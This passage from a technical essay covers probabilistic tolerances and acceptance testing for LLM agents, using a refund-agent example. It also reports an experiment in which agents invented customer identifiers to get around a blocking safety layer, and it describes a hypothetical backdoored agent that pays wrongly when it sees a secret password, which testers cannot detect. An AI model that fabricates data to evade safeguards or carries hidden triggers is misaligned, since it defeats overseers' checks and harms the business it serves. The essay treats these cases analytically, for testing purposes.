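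In a longer run, the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow, so *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) defines it recursively. The distance is 1 if the states have different labels, and otherwise it is the Kantorovich distance between their next-state distributions. The smallest solution of these equations is taken as the distance. It equals the probability that two runs ever reach states with different labels, when the runs are coupled to make that probability as small as possible.

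Gebler and colleagues also allow a discount factor λ, which multiplies the Kantorovich distance at each step so that later differences count for less. With λ = 0.9, the distance between the two "eligible order" states is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. If the agents differ only at the decision call, the fourth of five, the distance at the start of the run is 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or about 0.013. The same difference at the first call, where the agents classify the message, would give a distance of 0.018. Giving more weight to earlier differences is wrong for the shop, because the money moves near the end of the run. Discounting is more useful for agents that run indefinitely, where even tiny differences at each step can bring the undiscounted distance to 1.

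A related metric from reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. In the form that *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) sets out, with *r* for the reward and γ for the discount factor, it is the solution of

$$d(s,t)=|r(s)-r(t)|+\gamma\,K(d)\big(P(s),P(t)\big).$$

Rewards let the shop weight differences by how much they matter. Suppose each run earns 1 for a correct refund, 0.5 for an escalation and 0 for a wrong payment. Before discounting, the Kantorovich distance between the candidate's decision and the reference agent's is 0.015 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.0125. The distance is 0.01 for an agent that pays correctly with probability 0.93 and otherwise escalates. Both agents have the same total variation distance from the reference agent, 0.02.

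*What Can a Leaderboard Certify* (2026), a paper on agents that review biomedical literature, uses a distance from this family to compare parts of agent systems. This distance follows each system's own choices instead of taking the maximum over possible actions. For one part to approximately replace another, the difference that propagates from that part must have a small bound.

### What a distance of 0.1 means

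A distance of 0.1 means something different in each of these frameworks. The ε-distance between two agents is the smallest ε for which they are ε-bisimilar (or the limit of such values), so 0.1 means that at each step either agent can match all but 0.1 of the other's probability. In the undiscounted metric, 0.1 means that under the best coupling the two runs have a 10% chance of ever showing different labels. Fatmi and colleagues explain how to use such a distance to bound one agent's probabilities from the other's. If a tester has computed that one agent eventually pays a wrong amount with probability 0.03, the other does so with probability at most 0.13, and the tester doesn't need to compute the second probability if that margin is acceptable.

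With λ = 0.9, two agents could behave identically for 21 steps, always differ at the 22nd, and have a distance of just under 0.1, since 0.9²² is about 0.098. With rewards, a distance of 0.1 means that the agents' expected total discounted rewards differ by at most 0.1.

No general formula converts an ε-distance into a metric distance. Gebler and Tini (2013) explain in *Compositionality of Approximate Bisimulation for Probabilistic Systems* that ε-bisimulation neither accumulates differences along a path nor weights them by the path's probability. For example, suppose two agents behave identically except in a fraud check, which 30% of requests go to and where their behavior differs by 0.1. Their ε-distance is 0.1, while their undiscounted metric distance is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

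The metric can also be much larger than the ε-distance. Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, considers a communication channel that fails with probability ε each time it sends a message. Its ε-distance from a perfect channel is ε, but its undiscounted Kantorovich distance is 1, because the channel will eventually fail. An engineer will prefer the ε-distance if a slightly imperfect implementation counts as close to its specification, and the metric if the system must never fail. Desharnais also proves that the same recursive construction produces both distances, using the Kantorovich distance between distributions for the metric and the Lévy–Prokhorov distance for the ε-distance.

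*Computing Distinguishing Formulae for Threshold-Based Behavioural Distances* (2026) treats ε-bisimulation as one of a family of relations with thresholds. A distinguishing formula describes a property on which two states differ, which would help a developer find out why a candidate failed.

A tiny change in the transition probabilities can make the undiscounted distance between two states jump to 1, even if the states are bisimilar or start a small distance apart, such as 0.05. Fatmi and colleagues characterize exactly which pairs are safe from such jumps and give a polynomial-time algorithm to identify them. In their experiments, this check added little to the computation needed for the distance, so a tester working with estimated probabilities has good reason to run it.

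### Successive updates

Exact bisimulation is transitive, so if version 1 is bisimilar to version 2 and version 2 to version 3, then version 1 is bisimilar to version 3. With ε-bisimulation the tolerances add, so if versions 1 and 2 are within ε₁ of each other and versions 2 and 3 are within ε₂, we can conclude only that versions 1 and 3 are within ε₁ + ε₂.

Spork and colleagues demonstrate this with a chain containing states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. State *s*ᵢ moves to a state labelled *a* with probability *i*/*n*, and otherwise to a state without that label. These probabilities differ by 1/*n* between neighbouring states, so with ε = 1/*n* every state is ε-bisimilar to the next. Yet *s*₀ never moves to a state labelled *a*, while *s*ₙ always does.

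Suppose the shop's supplier updates the language model every month, and the shop accepts each version that is within 0.02 of the previous one. The probability of a correct refund could fall from 0.95 to 0.93, then to 0.91, and reach 0.71 after a year without the shop rejecting any version. After *k* updates, the shop knows only that the agent is within 0.02*k* of the original, which is no restriction once *k* reaches 50.

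The shop should therefore compare each new version with a fixed reference agent, not with the previous version. Every version it accepts is then within 0.02 of the reference, however many updates there have been. Two successive versions can still differ by up to 0.04, for example if one pays correctly with probability 0.97 and the next with 0.93.

To do this, the shop has to keep the reference agent in working order. If the supplier withdraws the underlying model, the shop still has the probabilities it measured, but they apply only to the operational profile it used to measure them. If it has to compare each version with the previous one, it can divide the tolerance among the updates. A total of 0.02 over ten updates leaves 0.002 for each, and detecting such small differences takes many more runs.

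An alternative is to require the relation itself to be transitive, so that it sorts agents into classes. This would also exclude the relation between the careful and careless agents, because every transitive ε-APB is an ε-bisimulation. However, the classes then involve arbitrary choices. Take three agents that pay correctly with probabilities 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91 and escalate the rest. With ε = 0.02, the middle agent can share a class with either of the others, but not with both. Spork and colleagues show that transitive ε-bisimulation can give different results for two chains that are exactly bisimilar. They also prove that deciding it is NP-complete, so all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

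The same paper defines ε-perturbed bisimulation, which holds if small changes to the transition probabilities of two chains could make them exactly bisimilar. For the refund agents, these changes could move both sets of probabilities to their midpoints, which are 0.94 for a correct refund, 0.0575 for an escalation and 0.0025 for a wrong amount. This relation is stricter than ε-bisimulation but, like ε-bisimulation, is not transitive between agents. Deciding whether it holds is NP-complete.

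### Additive and multiplicative tolerance

ε-bisimulation and total variation allow probabilities to differ by a fixed amount. For common events such as correct refunds, 0.02 is a small amount, but for a forbidden event it is large. An agent that pays correctly with probability 0.93, escalates with probability 0.05 and pays a wrong amount with probability 0.02 is still 0.02-bisimilar to the reference agent, which never pays a wrong amount. Over 1,000 eligible requests, the shop would expect 20 wrong payments instead of none. Bian and Abate use the same kind of case to prove that their limit on the deviation is the best possible. Their two states are ε-bisimilar, but one never reaches a certain label and the other reaches it with probability ε at each step.

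Differential privacy uses a multiplicative tolerance instead. It is a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member, and Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It compares the distributions *P* and *Q* of a program's output with and without one person's data. For every event *A*, it requires

$$P(A)\le e^{\eta}\,Q(A)\quad\text{and}\quad Q(A)\le e^{\eta}\,P(A).$$

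The privacy literature usually writes ε for η. If *Q*(*A*) is 0, then *P*(*A*) must also be 0, so this tolerance never permits a forbidden event. With η = 0.02, the factor is about 1.02. The reference agent escalates with probability 0.05, so the candidate may escalate with probability at most about 0.051. Its actual probability is 0.065, or 1.3 times the reference agent's. A larger η could allow that, but no η allows the candidate's wrong payments, because the reference agent's probability of making them is 0.

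A ratio bound can therefore reject a candidate over rare events, even harmless ones. If reminders have their own label, a candidate fails when it occasionally sends a reminder and the reference agent never does. Language models also rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero. The standard formula for next-token probabilities gives every token a positive probability, although some sampling settings remove the least likely tokens. A shop that wants to rule out an action entirely should do so in ordinary code, for example with a payment tool that rejects any amount other than the refund due.

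One can combine the two kinds of tolerance by requiring

$$P(A)\le e^{\eta}\,Q(A)+\delta$$

for every event, in both directions. With η = 0, this is a total variation tolerance of δ, and with δ = 0 it is the pure ratio bound. The candidate and the reference agent satisfy it with a factor of 1.3 and δ = 0.005. The factor covers the extra escalations, and δ is needed only for the wrong payments. A shop that sees these two numbers learns more about the candidate than it would from the single distance of 0.02.

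The matching behind ε-bisimulation can leave up to ε of the probability unmatched, and a forbidden event can occur in the unmatched part. Approximate couplings, which are often used in proofs about differential privacy, use two joint distributions over the same matched pairs, one that reproduces *P* and another that reproduces *Q*. The probabilities assigned by these two distributions can differ by a factor of up to e^η, plus at most δ. When δ is 0 and both members of every matched pair share a label, the two agents must have the same set of possible labels.

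Multiplicative tolerances also compound over successive updates. If each update may double the probability of a wrong payment, ten updates can raise it from 0.0005 to 0.512. But a probability of 0 stays at 0 after any number of updates.

### Indistinguishability

Another way to set a tolerance is to limit how well an observer can tell two agents apart. In Bian and Abate's guessing game, the best guess from a single trace is right with probability ½ + *d*/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between the trace distributions. The probability is 51% when *d* is 0.02 and 55% when *d* is 0.1.

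Cryptographers use the same idea with far smaller tolerances. They compare two families of distributions, *X*ₙ and *Y*ₙ, where *n* is a security parameter such as the length of a key. The families are statistically indistinguishable if their total variation distance is negligible, which means that it eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every power *c*, as 2⁻ⁿ does. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every test *D* that runs in polynomial time, the difference

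$$\big|\Pr[D(X_n)=1]-\Pr[D(Y_n)=1]\big|$$

is negligible.

The computational standard can accept pairs whose total variation distance is close to the maximum of 1. For example, a pseudorandom generator that expands *n* random bits into 2*n* bits can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random bits is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. An observer with unlimited computing power could list all the generator's outputs and almost always tell them from random bits. Yet under widely accepted but unproven assumptions, some generators produce output that no efficient test can tell from random bits.

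Statistical indistinguishability is too strict for comparing separately trained language models, whose probabilities will typically differ by far more than a negligible amount. Computational indistinguishability is closer to ordinary testing because it ignores any difference that no feasible test can find, but some of those differences could matter. Suppose an agent pays the wrong amount whenever a message contains a secret password. A tester who can't guess the password will find nothing wrong, but anyone who knows it can take money from the shop.

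Negligible differences also remain negligible over long chains of comparisons. A thousand steps that each contribute at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ contribute less than 2⁻⁹⁰ in total. Many cryptographic proofs rely on this when they compare two distributions through a series of intermediate ones. The same argument does not work with a fixed tolerance of 0.02 per step, because the differences can add up to a large total over many steps.

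### Preservation and cost

*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes closeness guarantees for one specification from those for a whole class of properties, which take more computation and can be looser. If the shop cares about only one property, such as the probability of a wrong payment, bounding it directly may be better than bounding a distance between entire agents. The complexity results below are for finite chains with known transition probabilities, and "NP-hard" means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

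| Notion | What it preserves | Cost to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bisimulation | All PCTL\* state formulas | Polynomial time |
| ε-bisimulation | Probabilities of events in runs of limited length, within a margin that grows with the number of steps | Polynomial time, of order *n*⁷ for *n* states |
| ε-APB | ε-robust PCTL formulas | Polynomial time |
| Transitive ε-bisimulation and ε-perturbed bisimulation | Everything that ε-bisimulation preserves, with classes for merging states | NP-complete |
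| Undiscounted bisimilarity distance | Probabilities of all events in runs of any length, to within the distance | Polynomial time |
| Discounted bisimilarity distance | Early behaviour closely, later behaviour progressively less | Polynomial time |
| Total variation between unlimited traces | Probabilities of all events in the traces, to within the distance | NP-hard to decide whether it exceeds a given threshold |
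| Ratio bound on one decision | Probabilities to within a factor, and all zeros exactly | One comparison per label |
| Computational indistinguishability | Results of all efficient tests, up to a negligible difference | No general procedure, and proofs usually need unproven assumptions |

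## Writing the tolerance into a specification

To use any of these limits in an acceptance decision, the shop needs a clause that two testers would apply the same way to the same results. The clause must define a failure and state what the failures are a percentage of. In the examples below, a session is one run of the agent, from the customer's first message to the agent's last action.

| Form of clause | Example for the refund agent |
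|---|---|
| Failure probability per call | At most 0.1% of model calls produce a wrong payment |
| Violation probability per session | A wrong payment occurs within 20 steps with probability at most 0.01 |
| Distance from a reference agent | The total variation distance between the two agents' outcomes is at most 0.02 |
| Expected loss | Errors and escalations cost at most €0.35 per request on average |
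| Deviation with a deadline | After a reply that breaks the style rules, the agent follows them again within three replies |

### What each form permits

The candidate pays a wrong amount on 0.5% of eligible requests and makes five calls per request, so 0.1% of its calls produce a wrong payment, which just meets the per-call limit. If its developers add five calls that only edit the wording of replies, the per-call rate falls to 0.05%, although customers receive as many wrong payments as before. Setting the limit for a named call, such as the decision call, is safer, but a session that repeats that call three times still has three chances to go wrong.

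Agents can also perform very poorly overall even when their individual actions are controlled. In a *τ-bench* experiment described by Dantas and colleagues, a safety layer blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the layer blocked one route, agents often invented customer identifiers to get around the block. The experiment covered only two open-weight models and nobody has replicated it, so the exact figures are weak evidence about other agents.

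A limit per session is easy to write in PCTL:

$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\,F^{\le 20}\ \text{wrong payment}\,],$$

where *F* with the superscript means "at some point within 20 steps". This clause permits a wrong payment at step 21, so a slow agent could pass just because it pays later. It also counts sessions, not payments. A session with ten wrong payments counts the same as one with a single error of one cent.

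Such a clause describes the agent, not a single run. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless apply PCTL formulas to the trace of a single plan. That trace either contains a wrong payment or doesn't, and neither result shows whether the probability of one is below 0.01. A person should also check that the formula means what the shop intended. The survey cites results for nl2spec, a tool that uses language models to translate ordinary sentences into a temporal logic without probabilities. The tool's accuracy was 44.4% without help and 86.11% when users could clarify what they meant.

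A distance clause that compares only overall frequencies can miss large differences between agents. Suppose 5% of requests show signs of fraud, and the reference agent escalates exactly those and pays the rest. A candidate that pays all the suspicious requests and escalates an equal number of ordinary ones also pays 95% and escalates 5%. The distance between their overall outcome frequencies is 0, but on suspicious requests alone it is 1. The clause should therefore require testers to compare the agents on the same requests, or at least within groups of similar ones.

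In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) compares overall frequencies. His drift score is a weighted average of the weighted share of rules that the agent is breaking and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the agent's recent mix of actions differs from the mix in a compliant calibration session. If the actions are "pay" and "escalate", this divergence is also 0 for the candidate that escalates the wrong customers. Conversely, the score can rise when customers begin to ask for different things, even if the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. Bhardwaj lists such false alarms among the limitations.

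For an expected-loss clause, the shop must price each outcome. If an escalation costs €2 in staff time and a wrong payment €40, the reference agent costs 0.05 × €2 = €0.10 per request and the candidate costs 0.065 × €2 + 0.005 × €40 = €0.33. Both meet the limit of €0.35. An agent that never escalates and pays a wrong amount on 0.8% of requests also meets it, at €0.32, because the savings on staff time offset the cost of the additional errors. An agent that is perfect except for one €3,000 mistake in every 10,000 requests meets it too, at €0.30. Unlike McIver and Morgan's refinement, this clause fixes a single valuation of the outcomes, so a shop that uses it should add a separate bound on the most serious errors.

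A deadline for recovery limits how long a deviation lasts, but not how often deviations happen. With a deadline of three replies, an agent can break the style rules in three replies, follow them in the fourth and start again, so that 75% of its replies break the rules. Recovery also has to be possible. An agent can make up for a rude reply by apologizing, but it may not be able to get back money it sent to the wrong account.

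### Average and per-request guarantees

An agent can meet the requirement "at most 1% of requests fail" but violate "every request fails at most 1% of the time." Suppose 1% of the shop's refund requests concern gift cards. One agent always fails on gift cards and never on anything else, while another fails on each request with probability 0.01. Both agents fail on 1% of requests on average, but only the second meets the 1% limit for every request.

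| Requests | Share of all requests | Gift-card failures only | Evenly spread failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 99% | 0% fail | 1% fail |
| Gift cards | 1% | 100% fail | 1% fail |
| All | 100% | 1% fail | 1% fail |

Both agents satisfy the average guarantee, but only the one with evenly spread failures satisfies the guarantee for every request. Write *f*(*x*) for the probability that the agent fails on request *x*, and μ(*x*) for the share of that request in the operational profile. The two guarantees are then

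$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,f(x)\le\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)\le\theta\ \text{ for every } x.$$

If every request has a failure probability of at most θ, the average is also at most θ, whatever the mix of requests. A guarantee on the average alone still allows some requests to fail much more often. By Markov's inequality, the share of requests with a failure probability of at least *c* is at most θ/*c*. With θ = 0.01, up to 2% of requests could fail at least half the time, or up to 1% could fail every time.

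The two agents' failure rates diverge when the mix of requests changes. If gift cards make up 5% of requests after Christmas, the agent that fails on all of them fails on 5% of requests, although nobody has changed it, while the other agent still fails on 1%. A customer who knows about the weakness can also send only gift-card requests.

However, a guarantee for every request is often too strict. A deterministic agent either always fails on a given request or never does, so its *f*(*x*) is 0 or 1. With any θ below 1, the guarantee would require it to never fail on any request. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about a proposed safety layer. The layer gives a definite verdict on each input, but its guarantee is still probabilistic because it covers a population of inputs.

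Testing every possible request is also impossible. A practical compromise is to set the bound separately for each group the shop can name, such as card payments and gift cards, and to test each group on its own sample. The guarantee is still an average within each group, so it can hide a weakness that affects a small subgroup. Another compromise is to require a failure probability of at most 1% on at least 99% of requests. The remaining 1% may always fail, so the overall failure rate can reach 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99%.

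In the assume-guarantee contracts that Bensalem and colleagues propose, a component promises a guarantee with a stated probability as long as an assumption holds. Suppose the clause is "if the customer paid by gift card, the refund is correct, with probability at least 0.99", and 1% of requests involve gift cards. A tester could take all requests and count how many satisfy the whole if-sentence. Requests paid for any other way satisfy it automatically, so an agent that gets every gift-card refund wrong scores 99% and passes. If the tester counts only gift-card requests, the same agent scores 0%. Bensalem and colleagues intend the probability to apply only to runs that satisfy the assumption, and a clause should state this.

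### (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfaction

The contracts that Leoveanu-Condrei proposed check single model calls. Bhardwaj extends the idea to whole sessions. His contracts contain preconditions on the initial state, invariants on every state and "governance" constraints on every action. Each invariant or governance constraint is either hard, such as "emit no personal data", or soft, such as "keep a professional tone". A contract can specify corrective actions for each soft constraint.

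Let *C*<sub>hard</sub>(*t*) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step *t*, and *C*<sub>soft</sub>(*t*) the share of soft ones. For a session of *T* steps, an agent (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfies the contract if two conditions hold. The hard guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,C_{\text{hard}}(t)=1\ \text{ for all } t\in\{0,\dots,T\}\ \big|\ \text{preconditions}\,\big]\ \ge\ p,$$

and the soft guarantee is

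$$\Pr\Big[\,\max_{t\le u\le t+k,\ u\le T} C_{\text{soft}}(u)\ \ge\ 1-\delta\ \text{ for every } t\le T\ \Big|\ \text{preconditions}\,\Big]\ \ge\ p.$$

The maximum is the highest share of soft constraints met at any step from *t* to *t* + *k*, or to the end of the session if that comes first.

Bhardwaj suggests a *p* of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses and says that 0.90 may be enough for agents that only give advice. With *p* = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3, at least 99% of sessions must have no hard violations. In at least 99% of sessions, whenever more than 10% of the soft constraints fail at once, at least 90% of them must hold again within three steps.

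These conditions permit more than the words "hard" and "recovery" suggest. One session in 100 may break hard constraints any number of times. If there are ten soft constraints, the agent may break one of them at every step of every session, because 90% compliance never triggers the deadline. Each guarantee may also fail in a different 1% of sessions, so an agent can comply while meeting both in only 98% of them. The definition also doesn't specify the distribution of tasks used to calculate the probability, so an agent that fails on every gift card could still satisfy a contract.

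Bhardwaj translates the conditions into two formulas, which he describes as PCTL:

$$P_{\ge p}\,[\,G\,(C_{\text{hard}}=1)\,]\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\ge p}\,[\,G\,(C_{\text{soft}}<1-\delta\ \Rightarrow\ F^{\le k}\,(C_{\text{soft}}\ge 1-\delta))\,].$$

*G* means "at every step", and the translation omits the session length *T*. An agent that runs forever with a fixed, nonzero chance of a hard violation at each step therefore fails the first formula for every positive *p*, even if it satisfies the original definition. Limiting *G* to *T* steps would fix this.

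The soft formula belongs to PCTL\* rather than PCTL, because *F* stands inside *G* without its own probability operator. PCTL requires one directly around each temporal operator, so a checker limited to PCTL could not process the formula. Adding the missing operator would change the meaning, because the clause would then require each separate lapse to end in time with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.99 and 20 independent lapses in a session, the probability of recovering from all of them in time could be as low as 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

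Readers have already interpreted the symbols differently. Bensalem and colleagues describe a contract that holds with probability at least *p* and confidence 1 − δ over windows of *k* steps. In Bhardwaj's definition, δ is a share of soft constraints and no symbol stands for confidence. A specification can avoid this confusion by stating in words what each number means.

### The evaluation of the contracts

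Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models from six companies. The main experiment covers all seven models in 420 sessions, and the other 1,560 sessions cover only four. The agents gave financial advice on ten tasks. In the main experiment, each model ran every task three times each with and without a contract, for six turns per session. With a contract, the agent's prompt included the rules, and the software prompted it to correct soft violations, while without one, the prompt included only the background to the task. GPT-4o-mini judged every reply against 12 constraints.

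| Mean over seven models | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard constraints met | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Share of soft constraints met | 0.829 | 0.982 |
| Soft violations per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |

The improvement in hard compliance was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. Soft compliance was worse with contracts for every model. Bhardwaj's data contradict his explanation that the contracts made existing violations visible. The same evaluator was run afterwards over the recorded conversations from sessions without a contract, and it found at most 0.30 soft violations per session for any model. If the violations had already been there, it should have found about six. The contract text may have made the agents' replies worse, or the evaluator may have treated the two sets of sessions differently.

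Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. With a contract, Grok-4 Fast had a soft compliance of 0.812 and 6.77 violations per session. Without one, Bhardwaj reports a compliance of 0.939 and 0.17 violations per session. If violations were proportional to the shortfall from full compliance, there would be about 2.2 per session without a contract.

More importantly for an acceptance test, the results don't include an estimate of *p*. They give the average share of constraints met, whereas *p* is the share of sessions without any violation. The 30 contracted sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 had an average hard compliance of 0.946 and about 58 hard violations. The estimate of *p* would be about 0.9 if these all fell in two or three sessions, but 0 if every session had at least one. GPT-5.2 had no hard violations in its 30 sessions, but an agent with *p* = 0.95 would have about a 21% chance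 of the same result.

Bhardwaj also combines compliance, drift, recovery and resistance to stress into a single reliability index. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.908 out of 1 despite averaging 4.23 hard violations per session. Under the contract, even one hard violation is a breach, so a high index cannot replace the hard guarantee.

Another experiment removed parts of the contract to measure their contributions. Without recovery, the reliability index fell by about 0.21 on average, but the number of soft violations stayed the same to two decimal places for all four models, so the drop came from the index's recovery component, not from additional violations. Bhardwaj describes the conditions as independent sessions, but such exact agreement across four models would be very unlikely if the sessions were independent.

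In sessions of 12 turns, the drift score stayed below 0.27. Bhardwaj takes this as support for his theory that contracts keep drift near a fixed level, but the score was generally still rising in the second half of the sessions. GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then reached 0.169 by the twelfth. Agents without contracts have no drift score for comparison. Bhardwaj also derives guarantees for chains of agents and for the benefit of recovery, under independence assumptions that these experiments do not test.

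Bhardwaj evaluated his own patent-pending framework using his own software, contract and metrics. He acknowledges that the metrics depend on what the contract specifies, and that his separate benchmark of 200 synthetic scenarios checks only whether the software applies its own rules consistently. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the models tested. The paper describes a comparison of the judge's verdicts with a human expert's on 100 sessions, but the discussion section omits the promised agreement rates. The definition can be useful without this evidence, but independent researchers would need to repeat the experiments before anyone relied on the reported benefits.

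### A model clause

There are few existing probabilistic specifications to copy. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues classified, 13 used temporal logic as their main formal basis and only one, ProbGuard, used probabilistic methods. ProbGuard uses past runs to estimate the probability of an upcoming violation. The survey lists probabilistic specification among ten open problems, on the grounds that deterministic requirements don't suit agents that behave randomly.

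The count concerns each study's methods, so a study in another category could still state a probabilistic requirement. The count is also probably too low, because one person did the original screening and a later check found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. One of them, AgentGuard, checks probabilistic properties while an agent runs. Bhardwaj's paper isn't among the 38 either, although it appeared three months before the search.

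The following clause for the refund agent uses the limits from the earlier interval specification.

| Item | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Events | A wrong payment is any refund that differs from the amount due or goes to the wrong account. A correct refund is one payment of the amount due to the right account. |
| Population | Eligible orders with a single claim, drawn at random from July to September 2026, separately for card payments and gift cards. |
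| Horizon | From the customer's first message until the case closes, or until 20 model calls or 24 hours have passed. The payment tool then stops working for that order, and any open case goes to an employee. |
| Bound (θ) | In each payment group, the probability of a wrong payment is at most 0.01 and the probability of a correct refund is at least 0.92. |
| Wrong-acceptance risk (α) | If the agent breaks any of these limits, the test accepts it with probability at most 0.05. |
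| Wrong-rejection risk (β) | If the agent's probability of a wrong payment is at most 0.005 and its probability of a correct refund is at least 0.95 in both groups, the test rejects it with probability at most 0.10. |
| Grader | A fixed version of a program that compares the payment records with the amount and account due. Before the test, it must detect at least 198 of 200 planted wrong payments. |
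| Changes that void acceptance | Any change to the model version, sampling settings, prompts, tools, content filter, refund policy or grader, and any new payment type. |

The population includes only orders with a single claim because a customer who splits a claim into ten gives the agent ten chances to make a mistake. The shop can send orders with several claims to an employee, or write a separate clause for them. Closing the payment tool at the horizon prevents a slow agent from passing the test and paying a wrong amount later.

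The clause defines β at stricter probabilities than the bounds because an agent just inside a limit behaves almost identically to one just outside it. No practical test could accept the first at least 90% of the time and the second at most 5%. If the candidate behaves the same way in both groups, its probabilities of 0.93 and 0.005 satisfy the bounds. But the reference agent is protected against wrong rejection, while the candidate falls short of the 0.95 needed for that protection and might fail the test even though it complies.

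Two groups and two events give four limits to test. An agent passes only if it passes all four tests, so each test can use the full α of 0.05. But the chances of wrongly rejecting an agent can add up, so each test should have a β of at most 0.025 to keep the total within 0.10.

An error in the grader changes the effective bound. If the grader missed one wrong payment in five, an agent whose true probability of making a wrong payment is 0.0125 would appear to be exactly at the bound of 0.01. The shop can measure the grader's miss rate before the test by planting errors. Softer requirements are harder to grade. Bhardwaj's example is a minimum tone score, which his software can check only if another program has already computed the score, so the check is only as reliable as that program.

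The list of changes includes the content filter because a cloud provider can change an agent's behavior without changing the model. In Bhardwaj's experiments, Microsoft Azure's default filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions when the prompt contained contract rules with words such as "prohibited". He switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording. Under this clause, either step would require a new test.

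A new date in the prompt can change the agent's outputs, so the shop should vary the date across its test runs to make it part of the conditions the test covers. If each new date counted as a change to the prompt, acceptance would expire every day. A change in the share of gift cards does not void acceptance, because the agent has to meet the limits in each group separately.

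## Deciding from samples whether a bound is met

The model clause sets the limits and the risks of error, but the tester still has to work out how many orders to run and how many wrong payments to allow. The tester can calculate both numbers using statistical model checking.

### From runs to a verdict

For the refund agent, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw an order at random from the population in the clause, and restore the orders database to its starting state.
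2. Run the agent until the case closes or the horizon arrives.
3. Check the trace for a wrong payment, and record 1 if there is one and 0 if there is none.
4. Pass the results to a decision rule, which accepts the agent, rejects it or asks for more runs.

Each result is like a toss of a biased coin that shows 1 with probability *p*, the agent's true rate of wrong payments. Sampling doesn't require a list of the agent's states, which is why Bhardwaj (2026) prefers it to exact model checking in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents after each change.

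Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, name several conditions for this procedure. The tester must be able to decide the property from a finite run, which the clause ensures with its limit of 20 calls or 24 hours. The system must have no open choices, because a simulation cannot show which of several possible distributions it is sampling. The tester must therefore fix a scheduler, such as "one claim per order", and the verdict applies only to that scheduler. The true rate must not be too close to the bound. If the shop can use only old records, it cannot choose a sample size that achieves its α and β.

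### Estimating the rate

The most direct approach is to estimate *p* and compare the estimate with the bound. Let *X*ᵢ be the result of run *i* and p̂ the share of failures in *n* independent runs. For any *s* > 0, the estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when

$$e^{s\sum_i (X_i-p)}\ \ge\ e^{sn\varepsilon}.$$

By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of the left side divided by the right side. Because the runs are independent, the expected value is a product of *n* factors, and Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to e^(*s*²/8) for results between 0 and 1. Hence

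$$\Pr[\hat p-p\ge\varepsilon]\ \le\ e^{-sn\varepsilon+ns^2/8}.$$

The right side is smallest at *s* = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2*n*ε²). Errors in the other direction have the same limit, so 95% confidence requires 2e^(−2*n*ε²) ≤ 0.05, or

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = 0.01, this gives 18,445 runs.

Even 18,445 runs may not be enough for the shop to conclude that its rate of wrong payments is below 1%. If 92 of them end in a wrong payment, the estimated rate is about 0.5%, but the interval extends one percentage point on either side and so reaches 1.5%. The interval is this wide because Hoeffding's bound allows for the same error at every rate, although counts of rare events vary much less than counts of common ones.

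The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 0.025, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have that probability. With 92 failures in 18,445 runs, the interval is about 0.40% to 0.61%, well below the bound. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend this method for estimating probabilities and advise against Hoeffding's. Even in the worst case, when about half of the runs fail, Clopper–Pearson needs only 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01.

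An interval is sound if it contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, whatever that rate is. The usual textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*), where p̂ is the observed failure rate in *n* runs, is not sound. After 20 runs without a failure, it extends from 0 to 0, which would mean the agent never fails, while the Clopper–Pearson interval extends from 0 to 16.8%. Wilson's interval, which AgentAssay uses by default, achieves its stated confidence only on average over possible rates. Bhardwaj keeps Clopper–Pearson for formal guarantees, which an acceptance test needs.

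### Zero-failure tests and fixed plans

If the shop only wants evidence that the rate is below 1%, it can require a number of clean runs in a row. An agent with a rate of at least 0.01 produces *n* clean runs with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 299. For any other small bound θ, about 3/θ clean runs are needed at the same 0.05 level.

The test needs only 299 runs, but it often rejects good agents. The candidate, with a true rate of 0.5%, produces 299 clean runs with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 0.22, so the test wrongly rejects it about 78% of the time. To pass nine tests out of ten, an agent would need a rate of about 0.035%, or one wrong payment in roughly 2,800 requests.

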